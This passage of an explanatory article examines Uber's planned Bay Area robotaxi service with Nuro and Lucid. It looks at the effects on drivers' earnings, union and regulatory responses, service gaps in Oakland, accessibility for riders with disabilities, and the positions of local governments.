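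Lucid's orders give it more security. They cover 35,000 cars, about 29% of the roughly 120,000 vehicles in Uber's commitments, although Uber's obligation has several conditions. Khosrowshahi said Rivian's robotaxi would have "a very affordable bill of materials", so it could undercut a large luxury SUV. It would also arrive around the time Lucid hopes to start building its cheaper midsize robotaxi.

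Lucid and Nuro both have reason to look for other customers. A safe first year in the Bay Area would be Nuro's best selling point. Lucid is planning European robotaxis with Bolt, one of Uber's main competitors there. As a Lucid shareholder, Uber would share in any profit from those cars while competing with them for riders.

### Do robotaxis hurt human drivers?

Uber says driver numbers and hourly earnings rose over the year in Austin and Atlanta, and it credits its hybrid network for the increases. It also says total trips, with and without drivers, grew much faster in both cities.

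All of that could be true even if robotaxis didn't help drivers. Uber was growing across the United States, and a city can add drivers because its population is growing or because fares are falling. Measuring the effect of robotaxis requires comparing cities that have them with similar cities that don't. Uber did not say how much hourly earnings changed in Austin or in comparable cities. If they rose 4% in Austin and 7% in the other cities, for example, robotaxis might have reduced earnings growth for Austin's drivers by about 3 percentage points, even though their pay went up.

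Hourly earnings can also rise while drivers take home less. A driver who works 40 hours at $25 an hour earns $1,000 a week. If robotaxis take some of the trips and the driver cuts back to 34 hours at $26.50, hourly earnings rise 6% but weekly income falls to $901. This could reconcile Uber's account with Gridwise's data on falling total earnings in Los Angeles.

The Los Angeles data has the advantage of being independent of Uber, but it has the same basic weakness as Uber's data because other changes also affected the city, including a slump in film production and the January 2025 fires. Waymo also sells its rides there through its own app, so Uber could reasonably argue that the result does not apply to a hybrid network.

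A better study would use the boundaries of the robotaxi zones. Waymo expands one area at a time, so researchers could compare drivers who mostly work just inside a new zone with those who work just outside it, before and after the expansion. They would have to account for drivers who move across the boundary. They would also need data on each driver's hourly pay, total hours and expenses, and Uber has most of that data.

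Waymo already provides an estimated 204,000 to 260,000 rides a week in the Bay Area, equal to the work of about 2,700 to 3,500 full-time drivers if each completes 75 trips a week. Some of those rides probably didn't replace a driver's trip, because the passengers would otherwise have walked, caught a bus or stayed at home. Uber says its trips grew faster in San Francisco than in the rest of the country in 2025, which fits that explanation, but nobody knows how fast they would have grown without Waymo.

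Drivers in dense cities such as San Francisco have the most to lose. Uber's shareholders have much less reason to worry, because the company's 20 largest American cities bring in only about 30% of its US bookings. Uber expects to serve a widening set of suburbs and towns mainly with human drivers for the next five to ten years.

### What drivers' unions can do

California's ride-hailing drivers gained the right to unionize in 2026, as part of a political deal that lowered Uber's insurance requirements. The Service Employees International Union backed the change. Drivers remain independent contractors. A union could bargain for higher pay, but that would make robotaxis more attractive to Uber. A union worried about jobs would need limits on the number of robotaxis, or payments to drivers who lose work.

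The Teamsters have taken a harder line, threatening to sue over the DMV's April rules. Their interest extends beyond ride-hailing because the rules also opened the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks.

In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of trips on any robotaxi platform during a three-year pilot, according to IT之家's summary. The rule would protect some drivers' jobs, but it would also benefit Uber, which could easily comply while it had few robotaxis. Waymo's own app relies on driverless cars and could not operate under the rule without hiring drivers. Waymo favored high license fees for new operators, which would also suit its own interests because a company owned by Alphabet can afford them.

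A rule like New Jersey's would eventually restrict Uber too. In the earlier example of a hybrid network, robotaxis took 450 of 1,000 Saturday trips, three times the share such a rule would permit.

### Oakland and other places left out

Uber told investors in February that robotaxi companies were creating "AV deserts" by not serving less affluent areas "like Oakland and parts of the East Bay". Waymo indeed did not serve Oakland, but it did not yet have the CPUC's permission to sell driverless rides there. It had applied on 28 January, a week before Uber's remark, and received approval in August for the East Bay and the counties north of San Francisco, according to a Mercury News article that Mass Transit republished.

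In May a Waymo spokesperson had no start date for the East Bay. The August approval did not set one, and service did not begin immediately. Scott Moura, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, said in the same article that service there was possible within months and "very likely in the next year". If Waymo still does not serve Oakland in late 2027, Uber's criticism will be much stronger.

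Uber's own robotaxi plan does no better so far. Its driverless tests are in four cities where the typical household earns well over $150,000 a year, compared with about $100,000 in Oakland. Nuro's driverless permit does not cover Alameda County, which includes Oakland, so Uber cannot legally send a driverless Gravity there.

East Palo Alto, a much poorer city than neighboring Palo Alto, would be an early test of Uber's intentions. It is in San Mateo County, which the permit does cover, yet Kothari does not list it among the first test cities. There may be a good engineering reason for that, but Uber would find it hard to defend leaving the city out of the public service after the remark about Oakland.

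Uber's better argument is that its human drivers already serve Oakland and will continue to, so nobody loses access when the Gravity launches. But if robotaxis took the most profitable trips in richer places, drivers could eventually find it harder to make a living from the rest, and some would quit. People in Oakland would then wait longer for a ride and still have no robotaxis.

### Riders with disabilities

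Robotaxis could help many people who cannot drive. Rebecca Long of the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, the Bay Area's regional transport agency, said in the Mercury News article that access for older people and people with disabilities was one of the technology's most exciting benefits. Robotaxis also have no driver who could refuse a rider with a guide dog. In September 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber, alleging that its drivers routinely refused riders with service animals or folding wheelchairs.

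The Gravity could make such refusals rarer, but someone with a folding wheelchair may still need help getting it into the car. A person who must stay in their wheelchair needs a ramp or lift, a way to secure the chair, and probably someone to secure it. The partners' January announcement of the Gravity robotaxi mentions seats for up to six passengers but no ramp or wheelchair-accessible version.

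Uber could send wheelchair users a human-driven van through the same app. This is practical and better than no service, but they would have fewer vehicles to choose from and probably longer waits. Comparing the average wait for an accessible van in the Gravity's service area with the average wait for other Uber rides would show how large the difference is. If wheelchair users waited three times as long, having both services in one app would matter little.

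California makes ride-hailing companies collect a small fee on each trip to pay for wheelchair-accessible service. Since CPUC staff do not count robotaxis as ride-hailing, it is unclear whether a Gravity trip booked through Uber would carry the fee.

### What Bay Area cities want

City governments cannot veto robotaxis on their streets, and not all of them want to. San José's mayor, Matt Mahan, welcomed Waymo's expansion to the city's airport, saying it would help visitors coming for sporting events in 2026, according to KQED. San Francisco's agencies fought the state's robotaxi approvals in 2023, but under Mayor Daniel Lurie, who took office in January 2025, the city let Waymo onto Market Street and its airport gave the company a permit.

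These two cities have some bargaining power because San José owns its airport, San Francisco owns San Francisco International, and both can set conditions for pickups. Airport trips account for 15% of the money customers spend on Uber rides worldwide, so Uber has good reason to stay on friendly terms with both cities. Even with the cities' consent, the Gravity would need permission to use freeways before it could offer a competitive airport trip from most of the region.

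Kothari's report on the driverless tests quotes no officials from Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos or Sunnyvale. The main regional worry is traffic, which Long expects to increase because "cities are not designed to accommodate autonomous vehicles". Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard, and a second large fleet on the same streets would add more empty miles. Uber could limit them by keeping its robotaxi fleet small and using human drivers only when demand rises, but human-driven ride-hailing cars also drive a large share of their miles empty.

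Khosrowshahi said in August that officials' concerns about jobs, safety and congestion were real, and that companies sometimes have to "slow down" to get lasting rules. Mayors will probably like that. Uber also has less to lose than Waymo by saying it, because slower rulemaking would give Uber's suppliers time to catch up.
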